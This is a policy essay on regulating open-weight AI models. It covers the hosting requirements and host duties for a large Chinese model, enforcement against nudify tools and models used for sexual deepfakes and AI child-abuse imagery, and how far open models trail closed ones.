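A minimum period of staged release would be the easiest rule to enforce, since a regulator only has to compare two dates. The right length probably depends on the danger. A few weeks may be enough to repair the worst flaws in widely used software, but improving defences against a biological threat could take years. An official would also need the authority to extend the period when early users find something serious.

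## Kimi K3 and the companies that run large open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Anyone can download them, but very few people own a computer that can run them. The weights alone fill at least 18 specialised AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will therefore go through a host, a company that runs the model for its customers. A host can identify its customers, look for abuse and stop serving a model, much as the developer of a closed model can, but American law doesn't generally require it to. People who want to avoid hosts can rent enough chips to run K3 themselves, probably for a few hundred dollars an afternoon.

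### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI offered K3 only through its own service from 16 July until it published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. Its mixture-of-experts design selects 16 of 896 blocks of weights for each token, so only 104 billion weights are in use at a time.

Outside testers rated K3 close to the best closed models. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* places that score three points behind the top closed American model and six ahead of the previous open leader, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot itself ran many of the tests on K3's model card but took other scores from independent testers. One of them, Vals AI, gave K3 71.6 on a corporate finance test and 44.2 on legal research. Claude Fable 5,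 whose developer had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude models, scored 71.8 and 49.5 on the same tests.

The card reports no tests of misuse. One of Moonshot's own coding benchmarks includes security tasks, and the card records how often three American models refused a task or handed it to another model, but it gives no such figure for K3. Fable 5 did so on 14 of 80 tasks.

The Kimi K3 licence is aimed at large companies. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Very large products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recalls that the licence for the earlier K2 added only the display rule. The blog Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot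 presumably chose the figure to earn money, but nearly every large host that obeys the licence also has to identify itself to Moonshot as a result.

### How much memory K3 needs

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at four bits each, which is half a byte. The calculation is therefore

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes,

and 1.4 terabytes divided by 80 gigabytes is 17.5, so the weights need at least 18 accelerators. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 20. The four-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and Moonshot probably kept some parts of the model at higher precision.

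Running the model also takes working memory for the text of each conversation. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so a sensible minimum is three servers, with 24 accelerators in total. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but it may use different ones for the next token, so a fast service has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory.

The same calculation for OpenAI's two open models shows how widely the requirements vary.

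| Model | Weights | Memory at four bits each | Smallest practical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight 80 GB accelerators each |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | One 80 GB accelerator |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 11 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |

A rule for hosts would miss most private use of the smallest model, because people can run it without a host. Kimi K3 has about 133 times as many weights, so most of its users need a host.

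### Ways around the memory limit

Newer hardware already makes K3 easier to run. Dell lists its XE9780 server, with Nvidia's B300 accelerators, as compatible with the model. Each server has eight accelerators with more than two terabytes of memory in total, so K3 fits on one machine. The server probably costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is too much for a hobbyist but not for a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group.

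For occasional use, renting chips is much cheaper than buying them. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for an 80 GB accelerator, 24 of them cost $72 an hour, or $360 for five hours. The company that owns the chips knows who paid, but it usually can't see what the customer asks the model.

A patient user can run K3 on even less hardware, because a computer can keep the weights on an ordinary drive and read only those it needs for each token, about 52 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a second, that takes about five seconds per token. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a hard question might take 10,000 tokens, or more than 14 hours. That is too slow for a business, but it could suit someone who wants a few answers without anyone else seeing the exchange.

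Compressed further, to two bits per weight, K3 would need 0.7 terabytes, or nine accelerators. But Moonshot designed the later stages of K3's training for four-bit weights, so the published file already includes the easiest savings, and compressing it further would probably make the model less accurate.

Distillation gets around the size limit more completely. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models it had trained on answers from its much larger R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion weights. Anyone who can run K3, or pay for its answers, could try the same thing. A small model usually loses much of the large one's knowledge, but it may keep the one skill an attacker wants.

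Still, ordinary users have a strong financial reason to use a hosting company rather than run K3 themselves. K3 costs $18 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*. Renting 24 accelerators for one hour costs $72, which would buy four million tokens of each. Only a customer who keeps the machines busy most of the day would save money by running K3 privately.

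### Who runs open models

Several kinds of company may stand between an open model and the person using it, and they can observe different things.

| Who handles the model | Example | What the company can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Moonshot | Accounts and text |
| A host | Ollama's cloud service | Accounts and text, though it may keep no record of the text |
| A routing service | OpenRouter | Accounts, the model and host for each request, and the text as it passes |
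| A company with a product based on the model | Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool | Its own users' accounts and text |
| A company that rents out chips | Any large cloud company | Who pays and how much computing power they use |
| A user with their own machine | A bank with one large server | Nobody outside the bank observes anything |

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, based on documents, written answers and briefings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on an American service provider's computers. One of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor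 DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba's sales records would therefore not reveal Airbnb's use, though the service provider presumably knows that Airbnb is a customer.

On 19 March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2 and presented it as its own coding model. Within 24 hours, a developer found an identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in data sent by the Cursor tool. 一色 reports that one of Anysphere's founders then admitted the company should have disclosed the base model. The committees worry about such renaming because it hides a model's origin, even though the adapted model keeps much of its original training and behaviour.

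But Anysphere also controls Composer, which people use through the company's service. An open model has in effect become a closed one with a new owner, and a regulator can easily find that owner. Anysphere reportedly used 85% of the computing power behind the next version, Composer 2.5, for its own further training. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, Anysphere used more than five times as much as Moonshot, far above the one-third threshold in the EU's guidelines. Anysphere may be one of the few companies the EU would treat as the provider of a modified model. By November, Anysphere was considering dropping Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

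### What the traffic figures miss

Most public evidence on the use of open models comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many models and hosts. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025 and exceeded 30% every week after 8 February 2026. Their share had reached 48% by the last week of June. Among American companies, their share was 58% in July.

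Sources disagree about how much American use of OpenRouter went to Chinese models in August. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes 60% of American business use to Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, writes that 60% of American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the open-weight traffic was Chinese. Either way, open models had come to handle a large part of the traffic on this one service.

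OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the share of open models in AI use as a whole, because its customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models. Companies that have settled on OpenAI or Anthropic can buy from them directly. The figures also count tokens rather than people. Rogin and Frankel note that developers favour Chinese open models for large batches of work and for agents that run in loops, and one such job may use more tokens than thousands of conversations.

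Other omissions bias the estimate in the opposite direction. OpenRouter does not record the use of models that companies run on their own servers, and the House committees warn that data from such routing services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Nobody seems to know by how much. The committees' three companies can't be used to estimate the amount, because the committees chose them as illustrations and not as a random sample.

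A model's share of traffic also doesn't show who ran it. A request for K3 might go to Moonshot in China or to a host in Texas, and 一色 points out that OpenRouter can switch between hosts offering the same model. Knowing how many companies serve K3 and what fraction of its tokens the five largest handle would be more useful for regulating hosts, but that fraction does not appear to be public.

OpenRouter can see much more than it publishes each week. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use by task, place and time. A regulator could ask every large host for similar statistics without asking for anyone's conversations. But even complete statistics from hosts would not cover private copies, which someone hiding from the police is most likely to use.

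### Duties a host could carry

**Customer identification** would require a host to identify paying customers before selling them access, at least above some level of use. Banks already do something similar. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal, which never became a binding rule, applied to companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have covered a host that sold only K3's answers.

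Under a narrower rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies from China, or certain other countries, a large amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS, the export-control bureau, expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. A supplier must treat a centre's refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

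This rule is meant for training runs and very large services. Its threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre could let Chinese companies run 31 copies of K3, at 24 chips each, and stay below the threshold. The rule also does not cover customers from France or Brazil, however they use the model.

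Its legal basis is also uncertain, because BIS used to treat cloud computing as outside export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered the practice, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks.

**Abuse monitoring** would mean screening requests or answers for signs of serious misuse, such as an attempt to break into a named company's network. American law does not seem to impose a general duty on hosts of open models to do this. A host can do so voluntarily because the text passes through its computers. It can also put back some of the filters that a private user would leave off.

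Some developers must file **incident reports** by law, but companies that only run a model don't have to. The three American state laws cover only developers, and they may not cover Moonshot either. By the usual estimate of training compute, K3 would cross the state threshold of 10^26 operations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. It would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 16 trillion, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for a smaller model in 2024. The EU's reporting rules may therefore apply to K3, but the duty would normally fall on Moonshot as the provider.

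**A duty to stop serving** a dangerous model would take effect fastest. Anthropic disabled two models within hours of a government letter in June, and a host could disable K3 as quickly. American hosts have no general duty to stop serving dangerous models, although officials have considered making them liable for security breaches involving Chinese models. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, and a restriction would probably be easier to enforce against a host in Frankfurt than against the developer in Beijing.

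Such an order would need to identify the model. DoorDash checks its model files with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, and a regulator could list the hashes of banned files. A host could then recognise an exact copy under any name. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the list would miss every fine-tuned version. To cover those, the regulator would have to require hosts to disclose which model each of their products is derived from.

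Someone also has to decide when a model is too dangerous to serve. The House committees write that the US standards institute, NIST, had identified a model from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. That model would be reasonable to examine, but a model can be the most capable so far without being that dangerous. Withdrawing a widely used model also harms its legitimate users, and the committees estimate that replacing one can take months of work.

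The committees' own proposals mostly concern buyers. In October the government made public an order that barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Agencies and contractors are easy to identify, so a ban could work for them. But it would leave hosts free to sell K3 to everyone else, and it would not apply to an equally dangerous American model.

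### Privacy, cost and the move to private servers

Many customers choose open models to keep their data private. When Ollama began offering K3 in August, it advertised that it ran the model in the United States and Europe and kept no customer data. A rule requiring hosts to store every conversation for inspection would remove much of that service's value, and the stored conversations would attract thieves.

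A host could monitor for misuse without keeping every request, by scanning each one as it arrives and saving only those that trigger an alert. In August OpenAI announced a way to detect abuse while keeping no customer data. But scanning requests one at a time could miss misuse that becomes apparent only over weeks. A customer who splits an attack into many innocent-looking questions might never trigger an alert, especially if a routing service spreads the questions across several hosts.

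False alarms are also a problem, because a security engineer who asks K3 to find a flaw in a program may send exactly the same request as a criminal. Customer identification helps because a host could give verified security companies more freedom, but the host would then have to judge who deserves it.

The cost would fall more heavily on small hosts, because a new host with five employees lacks the staff that a large cloud company already has to deal with fraud and legal orders. Hosts also compete heavily on price. A million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $18 with K3, $35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $60 with Claude Fable 5, and customers who chose K3 to save money may leave if the saving shrinks. A size threshold would protect small hosts, and Moonshot's limit of $20 million suggests that even a fairly low threshold could cover most of the market without covering every host.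 Abusers might then look for hosts just below the threshold, so all hosts should probably have to obey an order to stop.

Foreign hosts are harder to regulate. Someone in Ohio can buy access from a company in a country with no such rules, and the American government cannot easily fine that company, though it has some indirect influence. The new chip rule shows how a government can attach conditions to hardware and have them apply abroad, and an American routing service could refuse to list hosts that don't meet a common standard. Both methods weaken as other countries make more of their own chips and run more of their own routing services.

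Users have more reason to move to private servers when the duties on hosts are more intrusive. A company like Airbnb would probably show identification once and stay with its host, since building its own service would cost far more. A user whose host stores conversations and often refuses requests has a better reason to leave. Running K3 privately would mean renting or buying a lot of hardware, or accepting a long wait for each answer. But a user could run gpt-oss-20b on a laptop, so strict duties on the hosts of small models would achieve very little.

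### Hosts compared with large feedlots

Large hosts share some of the features that allowed Congress to regulate big feedlots as point sources. They are visible, they have owners, and an authority can set a size above which duties apply. Feedlots are measured by their number of animals, and an authority could measure hosts by revenue, number of accelerators or tokens served each month.

The comparison supports requiring large hosts to register, identify heavy users, report incidents and stop serving a model when lawfully ordered to. Permit holders already do similar things, and none of these duties requires reading ordinary conversations. The case for them is strongest for models of K3's size, whose users have few cheap alternatives. Compulsory screening of text is harder to justify until someone shows that it catches serious misuse without blocking too much legitimate work.

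Many cloud companies sell both a model's answers and plain rented servers. If a company bans a customer from the model service for abuse, that customer could rent 24 accelerators from the same company and run the model unseen, much as feedlot operators got around their permits by spreading manure on nearby fields. The ban should therefore cover both services, which requires the company to know its customers in each.

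Customers of companies that host large open-weight models can switch to a foreign service within minutes, and as small models improve, more customers can do without a host. Rules for hosts would be much less effective against a dangerous ability as soon as someone published a model that has it and fits on a single accelerator.

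## Sexual image abuse: action against users, repositories and payment firms

Few people can run Kimi K3 without a host, but open image models can run on a good home computer. Some people use altered versions of these models to make sexual pictures of real women and children, which is the best-documented harm from small released models. Companies and governments have responded by cleaning training data, removing models from repositories, cutting off card payments, suing websites and passing criminal laws. Removal has made the models harder to find, but users have reposted thousands of them elsewhere, and nobody seems to have measured whether total use fell.

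### From the developer to the victim

A developer first publishes an image model, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in 2022 and Black Forest Labs did with Flux in August 2024. Other people fine-tune these models, often to produce images in a particular style or of a particular person, and share the results on a repository such as Civitai or Hugging Face. Anyone can then download an altered version and run it in private.

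An easier route is a "nudify" service, a website or app that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The operator runs the model, so the customer needs no technical skill and never handles the weights. Many of these services appear to use open models, though operators rarely disclose which.

The victims include film stars and schoolchildren. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake picture) of someone connected with their school. In another survey it cites, 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake, which might only mean that they had seen one.

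Closed models can cause the same harm. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised versions of other people's photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million such images in 11 days. In January, X was able to restrict the feature for every user at once.

### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

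Hawkins and colleagues collected the public records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on the two repositories. About 2,080 were meant to depict real people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted nine in ten of these models and Hugging Face fewer than 200. The release of Flux seems to have increased demand, since uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

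All the "Celebrity" models came from only 2,804 accounts, and one account had posted 975 of them. A repository could remove many models by banning a few prolific users, although half of the accounts had posted just one model.

These figures count files and downloads, so they don't measure how much abuse occurred. A user can make any number of pictures with one downloaded model, and some fans presumably wanted a harmless portrait. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but the tags are unreliable because the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The researchers did not run the models, for ethical reasons, and they could not count models that circulate in private groups.

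### Counting child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to remove them, publishes the most regular counts. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 14%, which implies about 7,000 still images in 2024.

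| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Realistic AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Reports from British children who thought a sexual image of them was faked | – | 397 | 420 |

The first two rows show that still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to thousands. Offenders may have moved to video, or analysts may have come across different sites. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports, which rose much faster than the number of items. One report can cover a page with a single picture or hundreds.

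*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares the 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 with 4,512 in all of 2025, a total slightly lower than the one in IWF's own annual data. The increase is real, but 2025 was a low year for still images. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600, well above those for both 2024 and 2025.

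IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-generated pictures made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images IWF recorded in 2025. Girls appeared in 97% of them. The same child may appear many times, so the figures are not a count of victims. They also exclude images that offenders keep private, and they don't separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones.

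The last row of the table comes from a service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* explains that since 2025 children have been able to mark an image as faked. Some of the faked images are made with ordinary editing software, and some of the increase may be only because more children know about the service.

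### Cleaning the training data

The developer acts first, when it chooses the training data. Possessing child abuse images is a crime almost everywhere, so the developer has a strong legal reason to remove them. But no general law in the United States, Britain or the EU specifies how thoroughly it must search.

In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a huge public dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, contained links to more than 3,000 suspected abuse images. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Models already trained on the original stayed in circulation.

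Stability AI had also filtered most lawful sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5. A filter protects people only if users move to the filtered model, and they have little reason to move when the older one is free and good enough. Fine-tuning can also restore some of what a filter removed, and a developer cannot know in advance which private person a user will target.

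This result is weaker than the best one for dangerous biology, where text models trained on filtered data resisted a good deal of retraining. Casper and colleagues note that dataset makers commonly block websites with a lot of adult content, but that this is not standard practice. No published study seems to have measured how far such filtering reduces image abuse after a model is released.

Testing is also difficult, because a tester who produced an illegal image could be committing a crime. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers will be able to authorise organisations to hold abusive models for testing. Companies have no duty to test before release, and IWF wants products to be safe by design.

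### What repositories allow

By late 2024 Hugging Face had banned content that depicted people without their explicit consent. Hawkins and colleagues still found nearly 200 models of real people on the site, none of which mentioned consent. Hugging Face accepted complaints, but the researchers suspected that it mostly waited for them before acting.

Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban the models that could produce them, so an uploader could advertise a model with innocent pictures and hint at its purpose in the description. Civitai enforced its rule on children much better. The researchers found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse material and was removing five to ten a month. Those figures are the company's own, but they suggest that a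 repository can keep most of one kind of model off its public pages when it tries. In May 2025 Civitai closed the loophole for real people by banning all models of them.

Australia imposes one of the clearest legal duties. Its binding standard, in force since December 2024, covers sites that distribute AI models and carries fines of up to A$49.5 million. In November 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the standard, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after she raised concerns. Uploaders must now take steps to prevent people from using their models to make child abuse material, and Hugging Face must act on breaches it learns of. The commissioner did not say how many models Hugging Face had removed.

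In the EU, sites that host users' content must have a way to handle complaints about illegal material. American federal law does not specifically ban models made for child abuse images, according to IWF, so a repository there mostly follows its own rules. The UK's new offence, described below, exempts a site that does not know what it is storing and removes the file promptly once it finds out. The exemption is fair to a repository with millions of files, but it also gives the repository a reason not to check what it hosts.

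*Responsibility follows control*, an essay by Drupal's founder, compares regulating AI to regulating drink-driving. Drivers answer for what they do, but many American states also let victims sue a bar for serving a visibly drunk customer. By that reasoning, a repository should have to act on a model openly labelled with a real woman's name, even if it can't inspect every file. The essay itself proposes lighter duties for distributors, mainly checking where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it.

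Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia can afford more moderators than a start-up can, and regulators everywhere can easily reach it. It also sells the graphics cards people use to run these models at home. It is too early to tell whether the sale will change how Hugging Face enforces its rules.

### Card companies as regulators

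Payment firms have no general legal duty to police image models. They act through contracts, and a merchant that loses its card processor can lose most of its income within days. Since 2021, for instance, Mastercard has required banks to check that sellers of adult content obtain documented consent from the people shown.

Civitai's ban on models of real people shows how strong this pressure can be. In May 2025, its card processor was about to drop it over sexual content, and the company said it had to remove these models to continue talks with replacement processors. It also mentioned new laws in the United States and the EU. Complaints and bad publicity had not led to such a ban in two and a half years.

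The pressure affects companies that need revenue but has little effect on people who upload models for free. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploaders of "Celebrity" models had received only about $1,500 in tips in total, so money can't have been the main motive for most of them. Users who download a free file and run it at home don't pay anyone.

Payment firms' restrictions also affect lawful material. In July 2025 the game shop Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, many of them lawful fiction, after payment companies objected to some. A developer who loses income this way has no court to appeal to. Still, nudify services sell to impulsive customers, some of whom will give up if they have to buy cryptocurrency first.

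### Action against websites and apps

Nudify services are easier to sue than private users because they advertise, take payment and need a web address. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites under California's unfair competition law. The sites had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of them had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000.

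Regulators elsewhere have used other laws. Britain's Ofcom fined one operator £50,000 in November 2025 because its site had no proper age checks. The same month, a company behind several popular nudify services withdrew them from Australia after a warning from the eSafety Commissioner. Australians had been visiting them about 100,000 times a month.

These sites also depend on larger companies. Indicator, a publication about online deception, studied 85 of the sites in July 2025. It found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to deliver their pages and 54 had used Google's sign-in system. Each of these companies could stop serving a site without a court order.

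Apple and Google can remove an app from the only app store that most phone owners use. Both ban nudify apps, yet in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps that could nudify images in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The companies then removed dozens. Apple also threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes, according to an NBC News headline cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). App stores have no similar control over a model that someone downloads to a home computer.

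### Laws on images and laws on tools

The newest laws differ in whether they target a picture, a tool or a person.

| Law | Status | Whom it binds | Does it cover a private user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publication a crime since May 2025; removal duty since 19 May 2026 | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that carry users' posts | Only if they publish an image or threaten to |
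| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Passed in April 2026; not yet in force on 25 August | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | Yes |
| UK offence on intimate-image generators | Passed in April 2026 | Those who make, adapt or supply one | Apparently not for possession alone |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Companies that supply such systems or use them professionally | No |

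The **Take It Down Act** covers both real and fake intimate images. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek fines from platforms that fail to comply. But the removal duty applies only to images, so a repository might have to delete a sample image but could keep hosting the model that produced it. Civil liberties groups object that the short deadline encourages platforms to delete lawful material without checking. No independent study of the Act's effect appears to exist yet.

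The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further for child abuse material. It bans any "thing" made or adapted for creating such images, including a program, an electronic file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. A person has a defence if they received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. Managers can be guilty along with their company if they consented to the offence.

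The words "made or adapted" distinguish an abuser's altered copy from the general model it was built from. The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, and that a new law is needed because sharing the pictures was already illegal but sharing the model was not. The IWF had found an anonymous webpage with links to models of 128 named victims of child abuse, and in December 2025 it found 202 models on a single dark-web forum.

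The same Act also covers images of adults. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* lists the two offences on tools and mentions possession only for generators of child abuse images. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes a separate duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, under which people who fail to comply are personally criminally liable. Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent had already become a crime in England and Wales in February 2026.

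A US law against possessing AI-generated abuse material would face a constitutional obstacle. The IWF notes that one federal district court found the Constitution may protect purely private possession of such material, though not its production.

The **EU ban** makes clear that a nudify service is itself illegal, whatever model it uses. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices, so publishing the code is no defence. Fines should reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as for other prohibited practices. But the Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and it may not cover a hobbyist who gives a model away. Those people can only be reached through criminal law. In March 2026 EU institutions were still negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, possess or share a model designed to generate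 child abuse images. AI-generated images of this kind were not yet illegal in every member state.

### Where removed models went

Some removed models reappeared on another site. After Civitai announced its ban, users organised to save models of real people before the site deleted them. In July 2025 the technology publication 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of these copies. That is about a seventh of the number of "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai seven months earlier. The comparison is rough because the number on Civitai had changed since then and the copies may have included many of the most popular models.

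Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why. Someone posted a mirror, and a few months later Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than three million downloads a month. Most of those users were surely doing nothing wrong, but a repository that allows a mirror in effect reverses the removal.

Neither case shows how much people kept using the models. Civitai's tags, sample pictures and ratings made models easier to find than copies posted elsewhere under obscure names. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible. To measure the effect, researchers would need download counts for the same models before and after the ban, from every site that hosted them, and even those counts would not include private copies.

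The evidence on websites is similar. A month after San Francisco reported that ten sites had closed or withdrawn, Indicator estimated that the 85 sites it studied together attracted an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The lawsuit didn't end the trade, but the total might have been higher without it. The IWF's count for 2026 is rising, but better models and more searching by analysts could raise it even if enforcement is working.

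Export controls raise the same worry about use moving out of sight, but someone who makes sexual images on a home computer has to share them to humiliate or blackmail anyone, and the victim or a platform may then see them.

### Casual users and determined ones

A teenager who sees an advertisement for a nudify app may use it on a classmate without much thought, but may never learn to run a model at home. Removing the app, its advertisements and the easy way to pay for it can therefore prevent many cases even if the underlying model is still available.

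Suppose that 1,000 pupils would each make one fake picture if an app were easily available, and that ten people with their own copy of a model would each make 20, for a total of 1,200 pictures. If removing the app stops 80% of the pupils, the total falls to 400, even though the ten people still make 200.

This reasoning applies less well to child abuse material, because much of it comes from committed offenders who trade in closed forums. The IWF warns that the altered models they use are particularly difficult to remove from the internet, because they are small files that work offline. A possession offence still helps the police, because they can bring a charge for a model found on a computer they seized in another investigation, even if the owner has deleted the pictures.

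### Why punishing misuse works better here than for a catastrophe

Sexual image abuse leaves evidence that the police can use. The victim is often recognisable, the police can trace the picture to an account or a phone, and the offender may be a classmate. Because cases are frequent, legislators can also see where a law is failing and lengthen a deadline or add an offence. Britain added an offence when it found that its ban on the images did not cover the models used to make them.

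None of this holds for a rare catastrophe. Regulators enforcing a law against releasing a pathogen may have no cases to learn from until the first disaster, and a five-year sentence is unlikely to deter somebody prepared to kill thousands. The ten determined users in the example above would then be the whole problem. *Responsibility follows control* makes much the same distinction. It would let a government block a model's release only to prevent mass-casualty or comparably systemic harm, not ordinary fraud or abuse.

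Leaving image abuse to later rules still has a drawback, because most of them take effect only after someone has been harmed. A takedown request may limit how far a picture spreads, but the victim's classmates will already have seen it. Some victims can't complain because they don't know about the abuse. A woman may not know that a stranger has a model that makes images of her, and a survivor of childhood abuse may not know that offenders are using her old pictures to make new ones.

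## Gene synthesis and software repair: protecting the targets

Imprisoning an attacker does little good after a pandemic has started. It is safer to protect the materials an attacker would need and the systems they would target, which works whichever model they use. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders, and software makers can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Both defences take time to build. The best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, but the United States took 18 months to write its latest policy on DNA screening and will need almost another year to put it fully into effect.

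### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

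That figure is based on a lenient test for open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required its main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

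Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones. Companies with closed models also do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it notes that some private testers may have used hosts that ran the open models badly.

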